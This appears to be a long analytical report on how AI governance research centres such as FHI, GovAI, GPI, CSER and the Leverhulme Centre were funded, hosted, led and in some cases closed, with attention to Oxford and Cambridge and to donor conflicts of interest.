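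In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he pointed to GovAI's British base and leadership, its work with the UK's AI Safety Institute and its contacts with American officials. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reports that GovAI told a reporter it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate if required. The accusation had little to do with GovAI's funders, since its largest funder was American.

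There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money brought more people who share its concerns into policy work. Nobody has identified a report that it edited or blocked. Its grantees may have censored themselves, but nobody has documented this. Independent think tanks, a hybrid and a fellowship programme all faced the same accusation, so putting the work in a university would not have avoided it.

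The accusation has since become more dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, and it has close ties to Coefficient Giving. Some officials may now refuse to listen to a group that depends on Coefficient Giving, regardless of its findings.

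### Money from AI companies' staff

Coefficient Giving may soon be one large donor among many. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares, and roughly half of them take part. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so research groups have not yet received most of this money.

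The company also plans a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company will own the fund outright and says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That promise would not obviously rule out research on AI governance, most of which does not count as lobbying. Anthropic has not said it will pay for such research. If it does pay for it, the recipients will be taking money from a company they might need to criticise.

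Gifts from individual employees raise a less obvious problem. GovAI's rule against donations from for-profit organisations would not have covered a personal gift from an Anthropic employee, even one whose wealth was mostly in Anthropic shares. A donor who has sold the shares no longer has the same financial interest, but may still feel loyal to colleagues. A research group could ask large donors whether they still hold shares in AI companies, and publish the answers.

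Having more donors should make each of them less powerful, but it gives a group less security if they all hold shares in the same company. If five such donors each provide a fifth of the budget, a fall in the share price could reduce all five gifts at once. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. A group whose donors hold Anthropic shares could make them poorer if it successfully called for strict rules on the company.

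Coefficient Giving has a similar problem. Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $500 million to a non-profit in 2025, so his family will not profit from it. But the stake will still pay for more philanthropy if Anthropic does well.

Some donors now coordinate their grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made grants on AI risk since 2017 and is now closing, is sending much of its remaining money to a new scheme called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, from Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. Grantees funded this way depend less on any one donor's opinion. Several donors are anonymous,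 though, so readers cannot check whether those donors work for an AI company.

### A funder and a host

A university centre has to satisfy its host as well as its funders, and it can fail even when its funders are content. Oxford stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring although donors were willing to pay. An independent think tank has no host that can block its hiring, but it may have no other support if its main funder objects to its findings.

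A host can balance a funder's power only if it is prepared to pay people itself. Suppose a funder pays for eight of a group's ten researchers and leaves after a report it dislikes. Whether the group is at a university or a think tank, it soon shrinks to two unless it finds another donor. At a university, those two may be permanent professors whom the university pays, and they can go on publishing the same criticism. At a think tank, they would first have to raise money for their own salaries, the rent and the audit.

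## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute, and why did its AI governance team survive?

Oxford has never publicly given a specific reason for closing FHI. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history by Ough that draws on interviews with former staff, reports that the university told FHI's founder and director, Nick Bostrom, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Former staff mostly blame the Faculty of Philosophy, which they found slow and eventually hostile, but some also blame Bostrom for neglecting the faculty. FHI did not close for lack of money. A large part of a £13.3 million grant remained unspent because the faculty first struggled to process new appointments and then stopped them.

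GovAI, FHI's AI governance team, survived because it had left to become a separate non-profit in 2021. It could then hire people while FHI, in the same building, could not. This is the best evidence from Oxford for independence, though GovAI had other advantages. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which suited the faculty much better than FHI did, has also closed, and nobody has said publicly why.

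### From three researchers to forty staff

In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they took on some projects mainly for the funding.

The Oxford Martin School, which distributed Martin's money, gave FHI £2.5 million between 2006 and 2014, according to Sandberg. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for joint work on risk in the insurance industry, and private donors supplied most of the rest. The total was a little over £4 million in about eleven years, not counting competitive research grants.

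FHI received much larger sums after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Its researchers won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and later a €2 million grant from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. In those two years, Open Philanthropy committed about three and a half times as much as FHI's main backers had given since it opened.

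FHI used the money to grow. In 2018 it launched a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship for Oxford doctoral students. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and that most of its researchers were not philosophers. A comment quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, an online discussion of the closure, suggests that FHI outgrew its place at Oxford and had to upset its neighbours to make more room.

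### The freeze

In late 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost the right to hire staff and raise money. Its closing statement blames the faculty for both restrictions, while Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university. Neither the faculty nor the university seems to have explained the restrictions in public. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed they were meant to throttle the institute.

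The pandemic, which led many employers to stop recruiting in 2020, can hardly be the whole explanation for FHI's hiring freeze. GPI belonged to the same faculty and went on hiring, according to a former FHI researcher. The freeze also continued for years, although FHI occasionally negotiated an exception.

FHI's short contracts made the freeze especially damaging. Sandberg says dismissing people at Oxford is practically impossible, so FHI hired for two or three years at a time and extended about 30% of contracts. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but the institute had to keep recruiting to stay the same size. If a group of 40 people renews 30% of its contracts and hires nobody, it has 12 people left after three years. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

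Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs at FHI, left that month after sometimes working 22 hours a day. The faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. In 2022, FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure the following March from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to give back his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

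### What the friction looked like

It took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account at the faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. An FHI administrator jokingly named a unit of work "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing that many emails. At five minutes an email, that would take more than 25 hours. A donor with a signed university agreement may therefore still have to wait for a faculty office before anyone can spend the money.

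On another occasion, FHI could not accept a grant to expand its COVID-19 forecasting. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led the forecasting project that staff set up during the first wave. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to use it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Kulveit says that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and that he came to worry they would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied.

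Nobody can know whether better forecasts would have changed any government's decisions, but this is the clearest case of Oxford stopping FHI work that had a willing funder and a team ready to do it. An independent think tank could have signed a contract with the engineers as soon as its director and board agreed.

Hiring was hard even before the freeze. People from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed a record that other academics would recognise. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. New staff also had to fit Oxford's pay scales. A former colleague of Bostrom's told Ough that FHI once lost a recruit because the faculty was slow.

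Some of the disputes were petty. The university criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. When FHI moved to Trajan House, which it shared with GPI and several non-profits, university rules barred its staff from the building's nap room.

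All this stemmed from a disagreement about what good work looked like. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom said the faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, hire another. FHI's researchers did not have to teach, and their subjects changed every few years.

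FHI fitted in better at Oxford when it had less money. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, in part because its funders and appointment panels expected them. Open Philanthropy's money came with fewer obligations, so researchers could drop work they thought unimportant. Most donors hope general support will have this effect, but in a university centre it can also end the work that persuades the university to keep the centre.

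### FHI's share of the blame

Several people who admired FHI say it brought some of this trouble on itself. Sandberg, who worked there almost from the beginning, admits that the institute did not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with its faculty. It misjudged how people in other parts of the university would take several of its messages. He also thinks FHI kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

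Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration before he helped to start its sibling institute at Cambridge, is more critical. He wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his new colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the proper process or told the right person beforehand, and that its failure to do so had been making a lot of extra work for the faculty. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife.

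This story is good evidence that the conflict was avoidable in 2011, when FHI was still small, but weaker evidence about 2020. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that by then the two sides were too entrenched for monthly meetings to help. Some staff told Ough that relations had worsened in 2018, when the faculty got a new chair. The chair declined to comment.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote a letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some allies of the institute. In it, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

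FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this went down badly. A university may listen to a large donor, but a faculty chair is unlikely to support a centre that goes over their head. A funder in this position might have helped more by offering to pay for another faculty administrator, since a staff shortage in the faculty office was one reason FHI could not fill its posts.

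Almost all of this evidence comes from FHI's side, because the faculty has kept silent. Complaints about the faculty from people who lost their jobs should be discounted somewhat. Sandberg's admissions and Cotton-Barratt's letter deserve more weight, because neither man had any reason to make FHI look bad. Even so, the two explanations are compatible. Oxford's procedures were slow for everybody, and FHI's managers made enemies of the people who could have helped them get through those procedures. GPI was able to keep hiring under the same faculty, which suggests that FHI's relationship with the faculty mattered more than Oxford's procedures.

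### Oxford's statement and the 1996 email

Oxford answered Ough's detailed list of questions with a general statement. The university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that it had decided to close FHI "after such consideration", and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the institute's work. In another statement, to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, it called the decision difficult and FHI's contribution important. It mentioned no misconduct or shortage of funds in either statement.

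Some people outside Oxford suspected another reason for the closure. In 1996, aged 23, Bostrom had written to an online mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to describe how most readers would hear that claim. In January 2023 he learned that a critic had found the email and was about to publish it. He published it himself and apologised, calling it disgusting. Some FHI staff thought the apology insensitive.

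The university suspended and investigated Bostrom. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Bostrom says that when he later asked, the university told him the email had played no part in the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email came to light, but it may have made the institute harder to save. While Bostrom was suspended, he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. When his staff asked the university what would happen to them, it refused to discuss the matter with anyone but him. Within months of his return, the faculty decided not to renew contracts. The timing is suspicious, but FHI had already been shrinking for three years, and the faculty could easily have made the same decision without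 the email.

Ough thinks FHI's reputation also suffered by association with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had planned to give large sums to causes like FHI's but lost his business in a fraud scandal in late 2022. He found no evidence that the scandal influenced Oxford's decision.

### Escapes that came to nothing

As early as 2019, FHI's staff listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some form of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

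Over the following years they discussed several solutions. Bostrom could have kept charge of research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which are separate legal bodies with their own money, or moved to the Faculty of Physics. Talks with Physics took place. FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging those talks, but Ough gives no proof.

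Bostrom and his colleagues also considered leaving the university. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI still had most of its people and could presumably have taken many of them with it. His colleagues hesitated because they valued their connection with Oxford. Their caution was reasonable, because officials and academics attach so much weight to a university's name, but FHI had fewer people to take with it each year it waited.

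### How GovAI got out

GovAI faced the same choice in 2021, with less time to decide. Oxford refused to let Allan Dafoe keep his post there alongside his new job at DeepMind, so GovAI stood to lose its status as an Oxford research centre, which depended on his holding both.

Harvard's Kennedy School applied a similar rule when it closed Joan Donovan's project because it had no faculty leader. A university centre often needs a senior academic to take responsibility for it, and few people who study AI governance hold senior academic posts.

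GovAI said it left Oxford because of Dafoe's job offer, while Sandberg writes that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". Some of GovAI's people still worked at the university, which gave it a motive to be polite, and Sandberg was writing as FHI closed, when he had a motive to be harsh. Both accounts are probably right. GovAI said it had already considered setting up a non-profit, partly because administration would take much less effort outside the university, and Dafoe's job offer then forced it to act. It also said that most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so it had less need to be based at Oxford than FHI did.

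The new organisation kept much of the old one. Ben Garfinkel, its acting director, had belonged to the Yale research group from which GovAI developed, and had been with GovAI and its predecessors for five years. GovAI relaunched with a core team of Garfinkel, Dafoe and eight others, plus 18 affiliates, most of whom had their main jobs elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and the Centre for Emerging Risk Research funded it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an existing charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and handling its money until GovAI could manage its own affairs.

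GovAI stayed in the same building as FHI, in a neighbouring office. The two groups had a shared history and the same main funder, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI while he led GovAI. But GovAI had gained the legal power to employ people. At its relaunch it was advertising for a chief of staff and research fellows, inviting applications for a summer fellowship and planning its first conference, while FHI was unable to recruit.

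Garfinkel still led GovAI in September 2025, four years after the split. By then it had a board with members from academia, philanthropy and policy, and ran fellowships and a visitor programme alongside its research. It had also narrowed its focus to the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security. A think tank needs only its board and funders to agree to such a change, which would have been awkward in a philosophy faculty.

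GovAI has outlasted its host and survived its founder's departure, which many young organisations fail to do. It helped that Dafoe stayed on as an adviser and that his successor already knew the work. GovAI has not yet had to operate without its largest funder.

### The Global Priorities Institute closed too

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did most of the things that FHI's critics in the faculty might have wanted. It opened in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves and held 20 academic workshops. Its staff published in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and wrote or edited four books for Oxford University Press. In his 2024 article, Ough contrasted GPI with FHI as a comparable institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, less than nine months after the article appeared.

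GPI gave no reason in its closing statement, and neither Oxford nor the institute's main funder appears to have given one since. GPI had plenty of money until fairly recently. Open Philanthropy recommended almost £6.5 million for it in three rounds of support after June 2021.

The Global Priorities Institute had changed leaders more than once. Eva Vivalt, an economist, took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* set out her plans to do more empirical research, build a network of economists elsewhere and expand into psychology, while still returning to Toronto to teach. Vivalt later resigned for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales became acting director. Around that time, Vivalt said that funding was less freely available than before, but denied that money was the main reason the institute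 had decided to run one of its programmes less often.

GPI may have closed because it was short of money, had no director or was shut by the faculty. Its own staff may also have decided that other universities had taken up the work, since Vivalt thought most research of this kind now happened elsewhere. Without a statement from somebody involved, we can't reliably choose between these explanations. But the closure shows that a strong journal record is not enough to keep a university centre open.

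### What Oxford still houses

Oxford still supports AI governance research. In 2023, while FHI was still frozen, it announced the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and placed it in the Martin School instead of the Faculty of Philosophy. The Martin School had paid for most of FHI's first decade and exists to support research across disciplines, so it is an easier place for a group of computer scientists and political scientists to work.

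Open Philanthropy made its £4.25 million grant to the Initiative eleven months after FHI closed, going by the date in Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025). Open Philanthropy was FHI's largest funder and had seen a faculty leave much of its money unspent, but it still funded another centre at the same university, so it evidently did not conclude that Oxford as a whole was a bad host. The new grant is less than a third of the size of its 2018 grant to FHI, which should make it easier for a host to absorb.

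The Faculty of Philosophy has its own AI groups, including the Institute for Ethics in AI, which grew out of a £150 million gift that the American financier Stephen Schwarzman made to Oxford in 2019. The gift also paid for a new humanities building. A gift that large, tied to a building the whole humanities division uses, gives a university strong reasons to keep an institute going, and FHI never had that kind of funding.

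Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes the university meant the lab to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more respect for classical philosophy. If so, the faculty objected to how FHI worked or to the people who ran it, rather than to its broad subject.

Some of FHI's researchers have moved to independent organisations. Toby Ord, for instance, worked on AI governance at the Martin School after the closure, and by 2025 he had joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no formal link to the university.

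### How much the comparison can show

| | FHI | GovAI | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in Oxford | Faculty of Philosophy | Part of FHI until 2021 | Faculty of Philosophy |
| Leaders | Bostrom throughout | Dafoe, then Garfinkel | Greaves, Vivalt, then Bales (acting) |
| Main funder in later years | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
| Reason for closing or leaving | Lack of capacity to manage it, as Oxford told Bostrom | Founder's new job, and university restrictions | None made public |
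| Outcome | Closed after 19 years | Still open | Closed after 7 years |

FHI's history shows that a host can shut a centre that has money, staff and an international reputation, and that the centre's donors may be powerless to prevent it. Funders could have guessed this from the legal position, but they might reasonably have expected a university to keep accepting £13.3 million. GovAI's history shows equally clearly that a team can leave a university and keep its purpose and its donors.

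The claim that GovAI survived because it was independent is much harder to support. If GovAI had stayed in FHI, it would have lost its Oxford status when Dafoe left, and the freeze would have stopped it from replacing people, so it would very probably have shrunk. That is a reason to leave a host that has stopped a group from hiring, but not to avoid universities from the start. GovAI spent its first years at Oxford and has thanked the university for being an "excellent initial home". FHI's name and offices helped it to recruit when hardly anyone had heard of AI governance.

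GovAI was also lucky in its subject. Interest in AI surged after ChatGPT's release, about a year after the split, while demand for philosophical research on how to do the most good did not grow in the same way. GPI might still have closed in 2025 if it had been a separate organisation with its own board. GovAI might also have flourished in a more supportive part of Oxford, as the AI Governance Initiative seems to be doing.

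All three groups relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, so Oxford's experience provides almost no evidence about what happens when a main funder withdraws. That is the greatest danger for an independent think tank, and GovAI has not yet faced it.

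## What has kept Cambridge's centres open?

Two Cambridge centres study subjects that overlap with FHI's. CSER studies threats that could end civilisation, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies AI. Both have changed leaders without closing. Good relations with the university are the most likely reason they have stayed open, though most of the evidence comes from the centres and the university themselves. Varied funding is a weaker explanation, because FHI had plenty of money when it closed. The centres' master's degrees came too late to explain how they survived their early years, but they give Cambridge a reason to keep the centres now. This may soon matter, because the Leverhulme Centre's founding grant was due to end in about October 2026.

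### Three founders and several directors

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. Price was the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, Rees was the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, and Tallinn was a co-founder of Skype with money to donate. Together they could deal with the university, get a hearing from ministers and attract donors, whereas FHI relied on Bostrom for most of this.

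CSER also had a separate manager early on. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run FHI's administration, was its executive director in 2015. He was interim director in 2023, when CSER announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would take over and that Ó hÉigeartaigh would concentrate on AI governance and safety research.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), which describes a $1 million grant, the institute's support paid for Connelly's post as director for five years, and CSER could not have recruited Connelly without it.

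Connelly stayed for 18 months. CSER's *Matthew Connelly* dates the end of his term to January 2025 but gives no reason for his departure. Columbia University's *Connelly, Matthew* now lists him as vice dean for AI initiatives and a special adviser in the president's office, so he may have left for a better offer from his old university. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

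The gap between directors was only about two months. The donor had funded a post rather than a particular person, which presumably helped. If the rest of the money now pays Amadae's salary, it should last until about 2028, when CSER will have to find new funding for the post.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also given CSER over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a project called A Science of Global Risk, for which CSER recruited three people (CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*). The government's research funder is paying for CSER's part in the Evidence Exchange.

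Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both organisations fund CSER, so its funding is less varied than it looks. Still, CSER has not depended on Coefficient Giving the way FHI, GPI and GovAI did.

### £10 million for ten years

The Leverhulme Centre grew out of CSER. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, would give Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a proposal he had helped develop at CSER. Price would direct the centre, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The money would create about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities. The centre was one of four funded through a competition for "bold, disruptive thinking",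 according to Trinity College's *Pioneering Intelligent Futures*.

Few groups in this field have started with ten years of funding. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, for example, covers four years. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that a decade of funding would persuade talented people that they could make a career in the subject, and said the centre would aim to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant.

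It is not clear how far the centre has succeeded. Price dates the launch to October 2016 in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, so the grant's ten years ended in about October 2026 unless the trust allowed more time to spend the money. Neither the trust nor the university appears to have announced a successor grant. The University of Cambridge's fundraising appeal, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, invites donors and companies to become partners. It lists branches at Imperial and Berkeley but no longer lists one at Oxford, where Bostrom was to have led the work.

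The centre has nonetheless hired Rachel Adams, who founded a research group called the Global Centre on AI Governance, as executive director and research professor, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Stephen Cave, a philosopher, is academic director. The university would have had little reason to recruit an executive director if it planned to close the centre when the grant ended, but the appointment does not show where the next £10 million will come from.

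### An institute of their own

In November 2023 Cambridge put CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems, into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* places the institute in the School of Arts and Humanities, a group of faculties and departments. The centres therefore do not have to fit the standards of a single faculty, unlike FHI, which had to fit those of philosophy. Grant advised against tying academic think tanks to one faculty's standards.

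The institute also has its own administrators. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists 53 people in 2026, including an institute manager and a postgraduate coordinator. The institute classes 27 of the 53 as academic staff. An administrator who works for the institute has more reason to treat a centre's new appointment as urgent than a busy faculty office like the one FHI relied on, though the university's central offices still have to approve the appointment.

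Cambridge has not promised that the Institute for Technology and Humanity will be permanent. At its launch, the institute called itself a home for the three centres and an "umbrella structure". Becoming a department is a more formal step, and in December 2024 the university's General Board, which oversees teaching and research, proposed replacing the Bennett Institute for Public Policy with a full department (*Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department*, Cambridge University Reporter, 2024). There seems to have been no such proposal for the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Closing the institute would still be awkward, because three centres and several degree courses depend on it.

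### What the degrees bring in

The Leverhulme Centre's first master's degree, in AI ethics and society, was due to start in October 2021, according to Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*. The two-year course is part-time, so most students can keep their jobs. The centre has since added a full-time master's in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. CSER now offers a master's and a PhD in global risk and resilience.

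The best figures available are for the part-time degree. The University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI* gives a planned cohort of around 65 and four applications for every place. Mastersportal lists the fee as £26,136 for British students and £39,198 for overseas students.

| Who fills the 65 places | Fees from one cohort |
|---|---|
| All British | £1.70 million |
| Half British, half overseas | £2.12 million |
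| All from overseas | £2.55 million |

These calculations treat the fee as the price of the whole course. Mastersportal labels it "per year", probably by mistake. With two cohorts studying at once, an annual fee would bring in at least £3.4 million a year. That would be more than half of the £5.85 million that the Institute of Continuing Education, which runs the degree with the Leverhulme Centre, received from all its certificates, diplomas and degrees in 2023–24, according to its *Annual Report*.

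If a new cohort starts every year, the degree brings in at least £1.7 million a year in fees, well above the £1 million a year from the Leverhulme grant. The Future of Life Institute's $1 million grant gives a rough idea of what a senior post costs. If all of it went on the director, the post cost $200,000 a year, or about £160,000. With no other expenses, the fees would cover between ten and sixteen such posts.

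But most of the money has to pay for the teaching. The Institute of Continuing Education made an operating profit of £530,000 on its courses in 2023–24, about 6% of its fee income, but a loss of £665,000 after university overheads and investments. At a 6% margin, the AI degree would leave between £100,000 and £150,000 a year, not quite enough to pay one director. The degree has four applicants per place, so its margin may be higher than the average course's. Cambridge does not publish how it divides its fees between the department, the colleges and the Leverhulme Centre.

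The fees could therefore pay for lecturers and supervisors, but they are unlikely to replace a research grant. They still give the university a reason to keep those staff if a donor leaves. The university can let a research project end without breaking a promise to anyone outside, but students who have paid for a two-year course expect to be taught in the second year.

The income also seems fairly resilient. Student numbers on the continuing education department's part-time master's courses fell by 11% in 2023–24, but the department named the AI degree in its annual report as one that still attracted high interest. Overseas students come to Cambridge for four residential weeks and can enter Britain as visitors, so tighter rules on student visas would affect them less than full-time students.

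### The price of this security

A full cohort on the part-time degree has 65 students, who each write four pieces of coursework and a 15,000-word dissertation. That gives staff almost two million words to assess. Each student also meets a supervisor five times in the second year, which adds 325 meetings. Staff have to do this marking and supervision whether or not a government has just opened a consultation on AI.

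Supervision can also increase a centre's influence. One former student on the full-time degree credits it with helping to secure a job at the British government's AI Safety Institute, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*. The centre chose that testimonial to attract applicants, so it doesn't show what most graduates do. But a donor who wants more people to work on AI policy may think the teaching is worth paying for in itself.

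Short contracts have continued despite the new teaching. CSER's assistant professorship, which has a central role in its new master's degree, lasts three years. A research assistant's post that started in August 2025 was part-time and initially for 12 months, according to an advertisement on the careers site Bright Network. The degree makes Cambridge more likely to need someone in the assistant professor's job after three years, but no more likely to keep the same person.

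Hiring is slow as well. The University of Cambridge's advertisement for the assistant professorship gave a deadline of 8 February 2026, with interviews planned for late March and a start by 1 September. Degrees run on an even longer timetable. Anyone who wants to start CSER's master's in October 2027 must apply by 8 December 2026, according to the university. The Leverhulme Centre changes its optional modules every year to keep up with the field, but it could not switch its staff to an urgent policy question in the middle of a term.

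### Have the centres drifted away from AI governance?

A funder of AI governance might worry that a centre which has to please a humanities school and recruit students will gradually move to other subjects. CSER's recent appointments seem to support this. Connelly is a historian of state secrecy and population control. Amadae works on nuclear war and climate change as well as how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. An assistant professor there specialises in health security (CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*), and the 2026 vacancy was open to experts in disaster management or international security. In May 2026 the university publicised an open course on nuclear weapons that it had helped to launch (University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*).

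However, CSER was just as broad before the institute existed. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 description of CSER's work highlighted papers on extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. AI was one of several subjects then and still is. Amadae has written about machine learning in nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin, who is now an assistant research professor at CSER. Donors who give CSER general support should expect some of it to fund work on subjects other than AI, such as volcanoes. Those who want to support only AI governance should fund a particular post or project.

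The Leverhulme Centre still works entirely on AI, but on a wide range of questions. Its original plan put the long-term safety of AI at its core. Its current subjects include automated warfare and geopolitics, but also consciousness, feminist approaches to AI and the design of technology for different cultures. The full-time master's degree leans more towards governance. Two of the three paths it suggests to students are AI safety and governance, and policy and regulation. Adams's appointment also brings in a leader from an organisation devoted to AI governance.

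Recent news from the Institute for Technology and Humanity is more mixed. Of six headlines between April and July 2026, one was about Leverhulme Centre members at an EU scientific panel, while others announced projects on digital wellbeing and AI for social good. Six headlines from three centres are too few to establish a trend. Sorting every paper that CSER and the Leverhulme Centre have published since 2016 by subject would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done this. On the evidence available, the Leverhulme Centre has broadened its work without abandoning governance, and CSER has changed little.

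### Which explanation fits best?

Having several founders probably made it easier for CSER to change directors, since no one person was identified with the centre. But GPI changed leaders more than once and still closed, so orderly succession is not enough to keep a centre open.

The explanation that varied funding kept the centres open has a similar weakness. More donors would not have helped CSER if its host had stopped it from hiring, as FHI's host did.

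The centres' relations with Cambridge fit the contrast with FHI better. Price was a professor there when he co-founded CSER, and he said that the Leverhulme bid could not have succeeded without the university's existing humanities research centre. CSER wrote regular reports for a management board and published one as *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already learned at FHI how much a monthly meeting with an administrator could achieve. When the new institute opened, the vice-chancellor publicly praised it.

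This evidence is one-sided because universities do not criticise their own institutes in press releases, and nobody has interviewed Cambridge staff about their frustrations as Ough did at FHI. There may have been quarrels that never became public because neither centre closed.

Luck played a part, because the Leverhulme Trust ran a competition for bold new centres just as interest in AI was growing. Its grant funded the winning centre for almost all of its life so far. The two centres share a founder, an early manager and now an institute, so their survival is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

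Cambridge's centres are also younger than FHI was when it closed. CSER is 14 years old. FHI was that age in 2019, when it was thriving, a year before its hiring freeze.

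## What happened to American groups when founders left or grants ran out?

American groups have coped better with losing a founder than with losing their main funder. CSET has had three directors in under eight years, and Open Philanthropy gave it almost $39 million a few months after the first left. The Center for AI Policy survived its founder's departure but closed when its money ran out. CSET may now be losing its main funder, because Open Philanthropy's grants were due to last only until the end of 2025. CSET was still open and hiring in September 2026, with about a fifth fewer staff than in 2023.

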